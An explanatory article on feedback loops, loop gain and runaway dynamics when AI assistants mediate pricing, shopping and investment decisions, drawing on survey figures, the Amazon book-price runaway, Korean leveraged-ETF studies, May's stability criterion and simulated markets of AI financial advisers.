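# Positive feedback and runaway dynamics in societies where AI assistants mediate decisions

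## How AI assistants come to be part of feedback loops

An AI assistant is an AI system that advises a person or organisation, called its principal, or acts on the principal's behalf. A mediated decision is one that the assistant informs, recommends or carries out. Such a decision matters mostly to whoever makes it when few people have assistants, but when millions have them, mediated decisions change prices, rankings and queues, which the assistants consult before the next decision. This forms a feedback loop, because the effects of earlier decisions influence later ones.

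Suppose many households tell their assistants to buy coffee wherever it costs least, and two online shops both charge £10 a bag. One shop cuts its price to £9.80, and within the hour the assistants have moved most of their orders there. The rival's pricing software detects the lost sales and lowers its price to £9.60. The orders move back, and the first shop's software cuts its price to £9.40. Each cut moves orders to the other shop, which triggers the next cut, although nobody intended to make coffee so cheap. This continues until one shop's price reaches its costs or a manager turns the software off.

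This is positive feedback, a loop in which a change leads to a further push in the same direction. The word "positive" does not imply approval. In negative feedback, the change leads to a push in the opposite direction. This would happen in the example if the first shop's software raised the price whenever stock ran low. The rush of orders would then raise the price, the assistants would switch away, and the gap between the shops would close. Whether the assistants' switching amplifies a price cut or cancels it therefore depends on the shops' software as much as on the assistants.

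Runaway is growth that feeds itself until a limit or an intervention stops it. Positive feedback does not always lead to runaway, because the effect may shrink each time it goes around the loop. The factor by which the effect grows or shrinks on each pass is the loop gain.

Some writers use "assistant" more narrowly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines advanced assistants as artificial agents with a natural-language interface that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. This definition excludes chatbots that only give advice. The wider sense is more useful for studying feedback, because an order affects the price in the same way whether the assistant placed it or persuaded the user to place it. The two cases differ mainly in speed and in the chance that the user refuses.

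### Participants and channels

Four kinds of participant can form a loop: assistants, their principals, other people and other algorithms. Other people include everyone without an assistant, who still pay the prices and read the reviews that assistants have influenced. Other algorithms are programs that take no instructions from the principal, such as pricing software, search rankings, social media feeds and trading systems.

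An assistant that takes actions is open to feedback because of how it works. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent based on a language model as repeating a cycle in which it plans a step, acts with the tools available to it and observes the outcome. That outcome includes how everyone else responded. Two assistants that have never exchanged a message can therefore drive each other's behaviour through a price, with each reacting to changes the other caused.

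Besides prices, feedback passes through the messages assistants send, such as offers, refusals and booking requests, which can get a reply within seconds. Content and ratings work more slowly but last longer, because a product description or review stays on the page, where later assistants and people read it.

Unlike these, training data and adoption change the participants themselves. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens through training data. Developers train a recommender (a program that suggests items or content) on people's choices on a platform, the recommender influences their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. Adoption changes the number of participants. Gabriel and colleagues imagine that people with assistants find it easier to schedule meetings with one another than with everyone else, and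 so come to favour one another. If that happened, people outside the group would have a reason to get an assistant, and each one who did would strengthen that reason for the rest.

A change in demand for a single product can involve all four kinds of participant. Suppose an assistant recommends a little-known make of headphones to a few hundred principals, who buy them, like them and leave good ratings. The shop's ranking algorithm then moves the headphones up the results page, where people who use no assistant find them, buy them and write their own reviews. When another principal asks about headphones, that principal's assistant finds more good reviews and recommends the product more firmly. The original recommendation may have had very little evidence behind it, but there is now more, partly because of that recommendation. This growth can be slowed or reversed if the headphones sell out,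 the maker raises the price, or later buyers like them less.

That circuit is an illustration, and no one appears to have measured all of it, though parts of it show up in survey answers. According to The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*, the marketing firm Zeta surveyed 2,000 US adults who already use AI for shopping. It found that 43% had bought something from an unfamiliar brand because an assistant recommended it, and 88% used AI to compare products, prices or reviews. Nearly all (94%) cross-checked what the AI told them at least sometimes. Cross-checking should weaken the loop, but it would do little if people check against the same reviews the assistant used.

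Pedreschi and colleagues point out that librarians, friends and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before AI recommenders did. They argue that AI recommenders have magnified five features of that influence: its pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity. Traceability matters most for the feedback loop, because a platform that records both its suggestions and the choices that followed can use those records to train the next version of its recommender.

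Not every harmful loop runs away, however. Navigation services suggest routes that suit each driver, but may cause congestion if they send too many drivers down the same roads. Those roads then become slower, and the services stop recommending them. This feedback is negative, but it can still leave everyone worse off if the correction comes late. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a traffic simulation study in which travel times and carbon dioxide emissions could rise once the share of drivers using such services passed a threshold. The study concerns real-time route suggestions rather than conversational assistants.

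These loops also connect systems that different organisations are responsible for. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that emerge between agents of different organisations and that no single organisation's controls can reach. In the coffee example, each shop can test its own pricing software and each developer its own assistant, and every test may pass, because the price war occurs only when the systems are connected.

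### How far people already delegate

How much of this could happen now depends on how many decisions involve assistants. Most of the available figures come from the United States, and they show that assistants give a lot of advice but take few actions on people's behalf.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Some 42% used them to search for information and 20% to get medical advice, while 60% said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Fewer people use AI for financial or political information. *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election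 Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of adults do so.

In *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, Edelman reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The trend is more reliable than the level, since Pew Research Center, asking a different question, had already found in February that 24% used chatbots daily.

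Far fewer people let an assistant act for them than ask it for information. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 US adults in March for the research group Epoch AI. Among those who had used an AI service in the past week, 80% had at some time used one to look up information or get recommendations, but only 9% had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions for its user. Yet The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% of US adults use an "AI agent" for a personal task at least once a week. The figures probably differ so much because respondents interpret the word "agent" differently.

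Shoppers are also more willing to take advice from AI than to let it act for them. PYMNTS's *From Prompt to Purchase* reports that 23.2% of US consumers began their research for online purchases with AI in August 2026, up from 21.4% in June. In the Zeta survey, 9% would let AI buy holiday gifts without reviewing each purchase, 50% would allow it if they approved each one first, and 40% would rather complete the purchase themselves. The pattern extends beyond the US. In the agency VML's survey of 28,000 consumers in 17 countries, 82% used AI, but AI engines made up just 2.7% of the purchase stage, according to Marketing Brew's *Global consumers are using AI, but it hasn’t yet translated to shopping* (2026).

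For now, then, most consumer loops that involve an assistant also involve a person who reads a recommendation and decides what to do, which slows the loop down. The person may also weaken the loop, depending on how often people reject the advice, but none of these surveys measured that.

### Movements that resemble a loop

Many people's assistants may all move the same way without any feedback among them. A common shock is an outside event that moves many participants at once. When a storm closes an airport, thousands of assistants rebook flights within the same few minutes, and each would have done so even if no other assistant had. A cascade is a sequence in which each participant's action triggers the actions of others, and it may run in only one direction. For example, a parts supplier's assistant reports a late delivery, the manufacturer's assistant postpones a production run, and the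 retailer's assistant tells customers to wait, but none of this delays the parts further. A steady outside trend can also resemble feedback. If a government raises fuel duty every January on a fixed schedule, assistants will recommend electric cars a little more often each year, and sales may appear to drive their own growth even though they don't affect the schedule.

These cases lack a loop's return path, through which participants respond to the results of one another's actions. If participants could no longer see those results, the storm rebookings, the late parts and the rising sales of electric cars would all go ahead as before, whereas the coffee price war would stop after the first price cut.

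In practice, a common shock can also start a feedback loop. The storm is a common shock, but the rush to rebook may push up fares, and assistants that watch fares may then hurry to book before they rise further. The total change in fares is then part shock and part feedback. Anyone who sees only the total could easily blame the wrong part, which matters because the remedies differ. Slowing the assistants down would reduce the feedback but not the disruption caused by the storm.

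### The origin of the question

In April 2024, Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research, raised the concern about assistants in a short passage called "Runaway processes", part of a chapter on cooperation. They define a runaway process as one that accelerates itself through feedback loops, and say that such loops typically arise when many agents in a population interact. Their first example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped drive a sudden fall in US share prices.

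Another example is the peacock's tail, which the biologist Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 as a result of female choice. A female who prefers long tails tends to have sons with long tails and daughters who share her preference. As the preference spreads, long-tailed males leave more offspring, which further spreads both the long tail and the preference that selects for it.

The term "thrashing" is borrowed from computing. It describes what happens when several programs compete for a computer's memory and the machine keeps swapping blocks of data in and out to serve them all. The swapping adds to the processor's load, so the programs take longer to finish the computations that caused the competition, and the competition continues.

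Gabriel and colleagues write that the system made up of assistants, their principals, other humans and other algorithms will certainly be highly complex, so there is "ample opportunity" for positive feedback to emerge. They add that the surrounding society is changing culturally and that assistants are likely to speed up the change, as communications technologies tend to do.

This claim is rightly weaker than a prediction. Complexity adds paths by which an effect can return to its source, but some of those paths will carry negative feedback, and the passage contains no model or data to show which kind of feedback would prevail. None of the three examples involves an assistant. The point about cultural change is perhaps more useful, because it implies that a loop developers found harmless at launch may become harmful once people have changed their habits around it.

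Given this uncertainty, Gabriel and colleagues call for research to identify positive feedback loops early, establish which capabilities and kinds of deployment amplify or dampen runaway processes, and build in circuit breakers, which are mechanisms that let a society get out of a vicious cycle. They stress these mechanisms partly because human cooperation may be hysteretic, meaning that restoring it takes a larger reversal of conditions than the change that broke it. They also think that some runaway processes could do good if suitably bounded, for instance if assistants helped make discoveries that were then used to train better assistants.

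Ten months later Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, gave the concern a more mathematical form. (The two works are not independent: Iason Gabriel and Edward Hughes are among the authors of both.) Game theory usually asks where a group of agents will settle, and whether that equilibrium is a good one. Hammond and colleagues consider this too static for agents that keep adapting to one another. They propose to treat a group of agents as a non-linear dynamical system, a set of equations that govern how certain variables change over time. In the simplest notation,

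xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, θ)

where xₜ is the state of the system at time t, θ stands for the fixed parameters, and F is the rule that turns one state into the next. "Non-linear" means that the response need not be in proportion to the change, so that a small difference in the state can produce a large difference in what follows.

For the coffee shops, x would hold the two prices and each shop's share of orders. The parameters θ would include how far each shop undercuts its rival and how small a saving makes an assistant switch. This assumes that the assistants' behaviour is fixed. If they learn, or are retrained on past choices, their strategies become part of x, and θ holds the learning procedure instead, including how fast they learn. The system can then change in more ways, and a test of today's assistants is less useful for predicting how next year's will behave.

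Hammond and colleagues define a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output forms part of its input. This cycle can either amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. They also list other possible problems, including endless cycling, chaos and abrupt shifts from one pattern of behaviour to another. In one example, automated bidders take part in an auction whose rules make an honest bid the best bid. The equilibrium is good, but the bidders keep adjusting to one another and may never reach it, so an analysis of the equilibrium alone would not reveal this problem.

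Hammond and colleagues also expect more instability wherever fast agents become common. Competition pushes firms towards trading agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so those people have little time to react when something goes wrong. The evidence for this prediction is still thin. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that research so far has mostly dealt with small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems then in use.

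## Loop gain: when a disturbance fades and when it grows

In the coffee price war, every 20p cut triggers another 20p cut, so the cuts neither grow nor shrink on their own. Suppose instead that each shop's software answered a rival's cut with one half as large. A 20p cut at the first shop would lead to a 10p cut at the second, then a 5p cut back at the first. The first shop's cuts would be 20p, 5p, 1.25p and so on, and would soon be too small to notice. The loop gain, written g, is the product of the responses around the loop, so it would fall from 1 to ½ × ½ = 0.25.

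After n trips around the loop, a disturbance that began at size x₀ has size gⁿx₀. It fades if g is between 0 and 1, grows if g is above 1, and stays the same size if g is exactly 1. In the equation xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, θ), g is the slope of F at the resting state, meaning the change in the next state per unit of change in the current one. The slope may differ farther from the resting state, so the rule is only reliable for small disturbances. Many thresholds in later models are the condition g = 1 in another form, including the level of trust above which people and a retrained model lock in each other's beliefs.

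### Loops that amplify without running away

A gain below 1 rules out runaway, but the loop can still amplify a great deal. Imagine an advertising campaign that brings a product 100 extra orders every day, where each day's extra orders lead, through ratings and rankings, to g times as many the day after. The extra orders number 100 on the first day, 100 + 100g on the second, and 100 + 100g + 100g² on the third. For each unit of steady push, the level approaches

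T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Everything after the first term is g times the whole series, so T = 1 + gT, which gives

T = 1/(1 − g)

This holds only for gains below 1 in size, since otherwise the series has no finite sum.

| Loop gain | Total effect of a steady unit push | Rounds to reach 90% of that total | Rounds for a single disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | 7 |
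| 0.99 | 100 | 230 | 69 |

Small errors in g matter far more when g is near 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total effect from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the effect from 10 to 20. An estimate of 0.95, give or take 0.04, means the loop could multiply a steady push by anywhere from 11 to 100. Short trials can also understate the effect, because at a gain of 0.99 only 18% of it appears in the first 20 rounds.

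Loop gain is hard to measure in most social processes, but finance offers an unusually clear case. Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, studied funds that promise a multiple of a stock's daily return, usually double. A fund with $100 of investors' money and $100 of borrowed money holds $200 of the stock. If the stock falls 10%, the holding is worth $180 and the investors' share is $80, so the fund must sell $20 of stock before the market closes to bring the holding back to twice that share. The sale lowers the price further, so the fund must sell more. The loop gain is the amount all such funds must trade per unit of price change, multiplied by how much each unit traded moves the closing price.

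Sixteen of these funds launched in South Korea on 27 May 2026. Over the following nine weeks, the observed annualised volatility of SK Hynix, a maker of memory chips, was 136.7%. In Zhao's simulation, which is based on market data, it was 100.0% when the funds were negligibly small. The loop that Zhao models involves no AI assistants, and its gain can be calculated because the funds' trades follow a published formula.

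### The $23 million book

In April 2011 two Amazon sellers, bordeebook and profnath, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen recorded their prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's preferred explanation for this markup is that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere to fill an order.

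The gain per round was 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. When Eisen's laboratory first saw the listings, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95. Two rounds at this gain lead to about $3,536,675, and by the end of the next day Eisen did see a price of $3,536,675.57. The peak of $23,698,655.93, on 18 April, is ten rounds from the first sighting:

$2,198,178 × 1.2684¹⁰ ≈ $23.7 million

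On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. A multiplier also had to change, because under the same two rules bordeebook's price would have risen from $134.97 back above $23 million in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

Tested alone, profnath's rule would have looked harmless, since it only undercut a rival by a fraction of a percent. Together, the two sellers' simple programs were enough to cause a runaway in a real market, because the product of their multipliers was greater than 1. To stop the growth, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%. A seller who asks too much normally loses sales and lowers the price, but each of these rules depended only on the other seller's price, so the lack of buyers had no effect.

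### Several participants

With more participants, an effect can return to its source by many routes. The usual way to track them is with a matrix A. The entry in row i and column j is how much participant i moves in the next round for each unit that participant j moves in this one. The disturbance then follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ, where x is now a list with one number per participant.

Some patterns of disturbance keep their proportions from round to round and change only in size. The factor by which such a pattern changes each round is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, and it corresponds to g for a single loop. If it is below 1, every disturbance eventually fades, and if it is above 1, almost every one eventually grows.

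Take three shops whose software treats any price rise, its own or a rival's, as a sign that the product is scarce:

| | For each £1 rise at A | For each £1 rise at B | For each £1 rise at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next rise at A | £0.40 | £0.35 | £0.35 |
| Next rise at B | £0.35 | £0.40 | £0.35 |
| Next rise at C | £0.35 | £0.35 | £0.40 |

If all three shops raise their prices by £1, each then adds £0.40 + £0.35 + £0.35 = £1.10, then £1.21, and so on. The spectral radius is 1.1, so the increases keep growing. One shop alone has a gain of 0.40 and any two together have a gain of 0.75, so a price rise would fade if the third shop were not connected.

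The growth would also be easy to miss at first. If only shop A raises its price by £1, its next rise is 40p, and anyone watching A alone would think the disturbance was fading. But B and C have each raised their prices by 35p in the same round. A's next two rises are 40.5p and 44.4p, and by the twelfth round each rise is larger than the original £1.

*The Loop-Gain Matrix* (Woo, 2026) makes the same point about the Korean funds. If no influence is negative, the spectral radius is at least as large as the largest individual gain, so checking each loop separately can understate the danger but not overstate it. In one set of simulations, two groups of funds had gains of 0.35 each and influenced each other with a strength of 0.30, which gives a spectral radius of 0.65. With the alarm set at 0.5, a monitor that checked the gains one at a time classified every run as safe, while a monitor that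 checked the whole matrix classified every run as unsafe.

In the market data, influence ran mainly one way, from SK Hynix's funds to Samsung Electronics' share price. Most of Woo's estimates of the spectral radius were between 0.61 and 0.64, compared with 0.61 for SK Hynix alone. One-way influence is a cascade and adds nothing to the loop gain, but its effect can still be large. On Woo's cautious estimate, it accounted for about 41% of the variance in how far the funds' trading displaced Samsung's closing price.

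Similar equations appear in work on language-model agents that read one another's messages. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) models the spread of false claims with a matrix of influences, and the matrix's spectral radius determines whether a small error dies out or takes over. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) adds recovery: agents drop a fraction δ of their errors in each round and pick up new ones from their neighbours at a rate β. Errors spread when β times the spectral radius of the network exceeds δ. For example, if every agent reads four others, the spectral radius is 4, and with β = 0.1 the agents must drop more than 40% of their errors per round to keep them from spreading.

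The spectral radius describes what happens to a mistake after an agent makes it, so it can't rank systems in which most of the error comes from new mistakes. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents arranged in a chain accumulated roughly twice the error of agents in a star or a fully connected mesh, although the chain had the smallest spectral radius. Most of the error came from new random mistakes at each step.

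### Corrections that overshoot

Negative feedback can also make a disturbance grow. Suppose a road carries 100 cars more than it should, and navigation services correct by 2.5 times the error. They send away 250 cars, which leaves the road 150 short. They then send back 375, which leaves 225 too many, and the next correction leaves the road about 338 short. Every correction is in the right direction, but each error is 1.5 times the last.

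A correction of k times the error leaves 1 − k times the original error. Repeated corrections shrink the error if k is between 0 and 2, although the error changes sign each time if k is above 1. If k is above 2, the error still changes sign each time, but it grows.

Delay lowers this limit. Consider a correction of exactly the right size, k = 1, that responds to the error of one round earlier. Starting from an error of 1, the sequence is 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on for ever. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this kind of delay for groups of agents with a fact-checker. For a single error that would otherwise persist unchanged, the correction must stay below

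2 sin(π/(4δ + 2))

where δ, here, is the delay in rounds. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two and 0.285 with five. A fact-checker that removes half of each error therefore works well if it is prompt and makes matters worse if it is five rounds late.

Itkin tested this by having language-model agents estimate eight numerical quantities over a series of rounds. A separate program had the right answers and suggested revisions that would halve the error, and the prompt instructed the agents to follow the program's suggestions as well as their peers' estimates. When the program based its suggestions on the current error, the estimates swung from clearly above the truth to clearly below it, or the reverse, in at most 4% of runs for each of the six models. When it used the error from five rounds earlier, they swung this way in 58% to 100% of runs, depending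 on the model.

Because Itkin imposed the correction rule, the experiment shows that agents will pass on an unstable correction. It does not show that ordinary fact-checking is unstable. In a separate study of 400 factual questions, with a language model as the checker, Itkin could not determine whether delay made the answers' accuracy fluctuate more or less.

Positive feedback can turn a reasonable correction into an excessive one, as may have happened in Korea. Woo's calculation assumes that other investors correct 88% of the error in a closing price overnight. The funds then respond to the correction as they would to any price change, and with a gain of 0.61 they multiply it by 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6. By the next close the correction is roughly 2.3 times the original error, which is over the limit of 2, so the swings can grow from one day to the next even though the loop could not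 run away within a single day. Under these assumptions, the gain would have to stay below 0.56 to prevent growing swings.

The observed prices broadly fit this account. Zhao found that after the launch, the two stocks with these funds reversed an average of 75% of their first-day response to overnight US news by the next close, then oscillated for several days. Comparison stocks did not show this pattern.

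### How growth ends

No runaway lasts forever, because growth eventually uses up something it depends on. Suppose each buyer of the little-known headphones leads, through reviews, to 1.5 more buyers when almost nobody owns a pair, and that the reviews reach potential customers at random. Once a third of those customers own the headphones, a third of the people the reviews reach already have a pair, so the gain falls to 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. Sales peak at that point and then decline. About 58% of potential customers eventually buy a pair, according to the equations epidemiologists use for infections.

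This fall in gain as a process grows is called saturation. It can happen when the process starts to run out of people to persuade, money, stock or computing capacity. In Zhao's model of the Korean market, an unusually large order at the close attracts more traders to take the other side. Each further unit sold then moves the price less, so the gain falls as the order grows.

Saturation stops the growth but doesn't necessarily return the system to where it began. Itkin simulated a group of agents in which the correction could not exceed a fixed size. Swings began within about 2% of the strength the linear rule predicted, and the cap limited their size but didn't end them. The limit can also be high. A price of $23 million did not reach a limit in either bookseller's program.

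### Does complexity make runaway likely?

Gabriel and colleagues infer positive feedback from complexity, and loop gain helps to test that inference. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a similar argument and warns that feedback among AI systems could lead to rapid and dangerous self-reinforcing processes, especially where the systems are interconnected. Inferring runaway from complexity requires assuming that the system is complex, that complexity produces positive loops, and that some of these loops have a gain above 1.

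The weak point in an argument for runaway growth is the loop gain, since few would dispute that the system is complex or that it contains some positive loops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that computing power, energy, data, the pace of experiments and diminishing returns may all limit the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. A diagram of that loop shows that growth could feed itself, but doesn't show how fast it would happen or whether each round would be larger than the last.

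The best support for the argument comes from ecology and doesn't require finding any particular loop. In 1972 Robert May asked whether a large complex system would be stable. Many ecologists at the time believed that complexity made ecosystems stable, and *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as something of a polemic against that view.

May imagined a community of S species in which any two interact with probability C. As *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) sets out the assumptions, the strengths of the interactions are random, with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and each species left to itself returns to its normal level at the same rate d. If time is measured so that d = 1, a large system of this kind is almost certain to be stable if

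σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if the left-hand side is greater than 1. With 100 species, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, and the community is stable. Doubling the number of species to 200 raises it to 1.34, and a small disturbance now grows, although no individual interaction has become any stronger.

May's model already allows for the negative loops that complexity adds. Its interactions average zero, so it contains positive and negative loops in equal measure, but it still becomes unstable as it grows. The arrangement of the interactions matters more than this balance. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, describes how Stefano Allesina and Si Tang revised the criterion in 2012 for predators and prey, where one species gains and the other loses. If ρ is the correlation between the two species' effects on each other, the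 left-hand side becomes σ√(SC)(1 + ρ). With ρ = −0.5, the value for the unstable community of 200 species is 0.67, which makes it stable again.

Buyers and sellers resemble predators and prey, since higher demand raises the price and a higher price lowers demand. Two people who copy each other reinforce each other's choices instead, and pairs like that make ρ positive and the system less stable. We can therefore infer little about stability from the number of participants and connections without some idea of which kind of pair is more common.

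May's criterion also assumes that every component responds to disturbances at the same rate, but in real networks the rates differ. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) argues that these differences help to keep large systems stable. Assistants act in seconds and people can take days, but nobody has yet applied the result to them. A system is unstable in May's sense if a small disturbance grows at first. The system may then oscillate or settle somewhere else rather than run away.

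The most important difference for assistants is probably that May keeps σ fixed as S increases. In a large market, each participant has very little influence on any other. One more household among a million, for example, barely affects the price of coffee. With 10,000 participants, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.003, σ√(SC) is only about 0.09, and the system is far more stable than the community of 100 species.

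That calculation assumes that the influences average zero and so mostly cancel out. If they mostly push in the same direction, they add up, and the system becomes unstable once the number of influences on each participant, multiplied by their average strength, exceeds 1. Each of the 10,000 participants responds to about 1,000 others, so an average influence of just over 0.001 would make the system unstable. The stability of a large population of assistants may therefore depend less on their number than on how often they push in the same direction.

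## Many assistants acting alike: shared models, shared rules and runs

Suppose a thousand households let AI assistants manage their savings, and all the assistants sell their shares in one bank on the same Tuesday. They may all run on the same trained AI model and therefore reach the same gloomy assessment of the bank's accounts. Their assessments could also differ, but they may all follow a rule to sell whenever a share's price swings by more than a set amount, as it did that day. Or each assistant may rate the bank as sound but sell because it expects the others to sell and the price to fall.

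Sales alone don't distinguish these cases, but feedback plays a different part in each. A shared view acts like a common shock, and the selling stops once all the assistants have sold. A shared rule creates feedback because the sales make the price swing more, which can trigger the same rule in assistants with higher thresholds. When assistants sell because they expect others to, which economists call a run, the feedback works through expectations, so the run can start before anyone has sold anything.

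### The effective number of decision-makers

The average judgement of a crowd is usually steadier than one person's, because individual errors partly cancel. Correlated decisions, which tend to go the same way, cancel less. Suppose each of N assistants makes a decision that varies with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average decision is

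(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the decisions were independent, this would be σ²/N. The group is therefore as variable as a smaller group of independent decision-makers, whose number is

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When N is large, the denominator is close to Nρ, so the N cancels and leaves about 1/ρ. Each decision has a part that all the assistants share and a part of its own. Adding assistants averages away the individual parts but not the shared part, which is the same in every decision.

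| Correlation between any two | Effective number, 10 assistants | 1,000 assistants | 1,000,000 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Nobody who compared two assistants would notice a correlation of 0.01 between them, and it hardly matters in a group of ten. But it makes a million assistants behave like 100 independent ones. Tests on a few assistants are therefore a poor guide to how a large population will behave.

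### How alike different models are

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimated the effective number for AI financial advice. The correlation between two clients' assistants depends on three quantities: H, the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider; ρₓ, the correlation between different providers' models; and h, the share of the variation in an assistant's views that comes from the client's own circumstances. The average correlation is

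ρ = (1 − h)(ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ)H)

In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. With ρₓ = 0.48 and h = 0.4, the correlation is 0.49 and the effective number is about 2.0, however many clients there are. Business customers spread their spending over more providers, so the effective number based on their market shares is higher, at 2.7. Even if no two clients shared a provider, it would reach only 3.5, because the providers' models resemble one another.

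The result is sensitive to h, which is assumed. If personal circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation rather than 40%, the effective number would be about 6.

The figure of 0.48 comes from a simulated market in which Jillian Ross and colleagues had language models trade. Kohli also cites an estimate of 0.78 for the correlation between two leading models' sentiment scores. Both numbers measure agreement, which does not always mean shared error, since two models will also agree when both correctly recognise bad news.

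Evidence on shared errors is patchier but points the same way. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes an experiment at the University of Liechtenstein with ten trading systems built on language models. The researchers fooled all ten by altering financial headlines in ways a human reader would barely notice, such as swapping letters for near-identical characters. In a separate test by the investment firm Elm Partners, four popular models bet on shares and bonds after reading newspaper front pages. All four took too much risk, with volatility of 20% to 40% when roughly 7% to 15% suited the client's profile. When errors like these run in the same direction across millions of clients, they add up instead of partly cancelling as independent errors would.

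### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli then asked whether such similar advice makes market crashes worse. No large-scale data on trading by assistants exist yet, so Kohli built an agent-based model, which simulates many interacting decision-makers to study their combined effect.

Each client in the model has an assistant that forms views on 20 shares, picks a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. Half the assistants have a volatility target, a rule that cuts the client's holdings when prices become more erratic. About 30% have a drawdown rule, which halves the holdings after a loss of 15%. Clients also consult their assistants more often after large market moves. Kohli generated the underlying price changes by resampling 8,312 days of real returns on 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, in blocks that preserve the clustering of turbulent days. The assistants'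 orders push prices away from the resampled path, and the push grows with the square root of the accumulated imbalance between buying and selling.

The main outcome, called tail loss here, is the five-day fall caused by the assistants' own trading that is exceeded in only 1% of periods. It was 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when assistants managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Doubling the tail loss takes roughly a fourfold increase in the assistants' share. Over ten simulated years, ordinary volatility was 19.5% without assistants and 19.7% with a 15% share, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would probably miss the increase in tail loss.

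Kohli compared these assistants with a traditional robo-adviser, an automated service that used the same views but reviewed clients on staggered dates, each once every 21 trading days. Tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the assistants, depending on their market share. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. At a 5% share, the ratio of 1.82 came from only three pairs of runs, so its margin of error was 0.79.

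The assistants worsened fast crashes the most. When Kohli replayed the actual returns of early 2020 with assistants managing 10% of the market, they deepened the fall by 858 basis points, from 39.7% to about 48%. In a replay of 2008, they made the fall 148 basis points shallower. They sold early in that long decline and bought back as volatility subsided, before the market reached the bottom.

### Why more providers did not help

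In the simulation, splitting the market among more providers had no clear effect on tail losses. Switching from today's market shares to ten equal providers changed them by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The split would be expected to help if the assistants' views are equivalent to those of two investors.

The main reason is that the assistants mostly judge shares against each other. An assistant that favours a drug company over an airline buys shares in the first and sells shares in the second. If a million assistants do the same, the two prices move apart, but the market as a whole stays roughly where it was. The whole market falls when assistants move from shares into cash, which in this model they do mainly because of the risk rules. Every provider's assistants follow those rules, so changing the provider does not change the selling.

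Concentrated views even offset some of the selling's effect on prices, because prices move with the square root of the order imbalance. Suppose one share has a buying imbalance of 4 units and another a selling imbalance of 4, so that their prices stand 2 above and 2 below normal. If the risk rules now sell 1 unit of each, the imbalances become +3 and −5, the prices move to +1.73 and −2.24, and the average fall is only 0.25. Had both imbalances been zero, the same sales would have lowered both prices by 1. Kohli tested this explanation by making prices respond in proportion to orders. Concentration then reduced tail losses by less, as expected if the explanation is right, although the margins of error for the two estimates overlap.

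How clients are divided among providers does matter when one provider's error makes its assistants pessimistic about shares in general. Kohli fed a false, pessimistic signal to the clients of a single provider for five days. The market fell by up to 105 basis points if that provider had 80% of the clients, 67 if it had 40%, and 19 if it was one of ten equal providers. If the signal reached every provider, the fall was about 122 basis points under today's market shares and 128 with ten equal providers. Having many providers therefore limits the damage from a fault in one company's model, but not from a false story that all the models accept. The finding that more providers do not reduce market-wide selling also depends on how often real assistants revise their outlook for the whole market rather than for particular shares, and nobody has measured this.

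### Spreading out the selling

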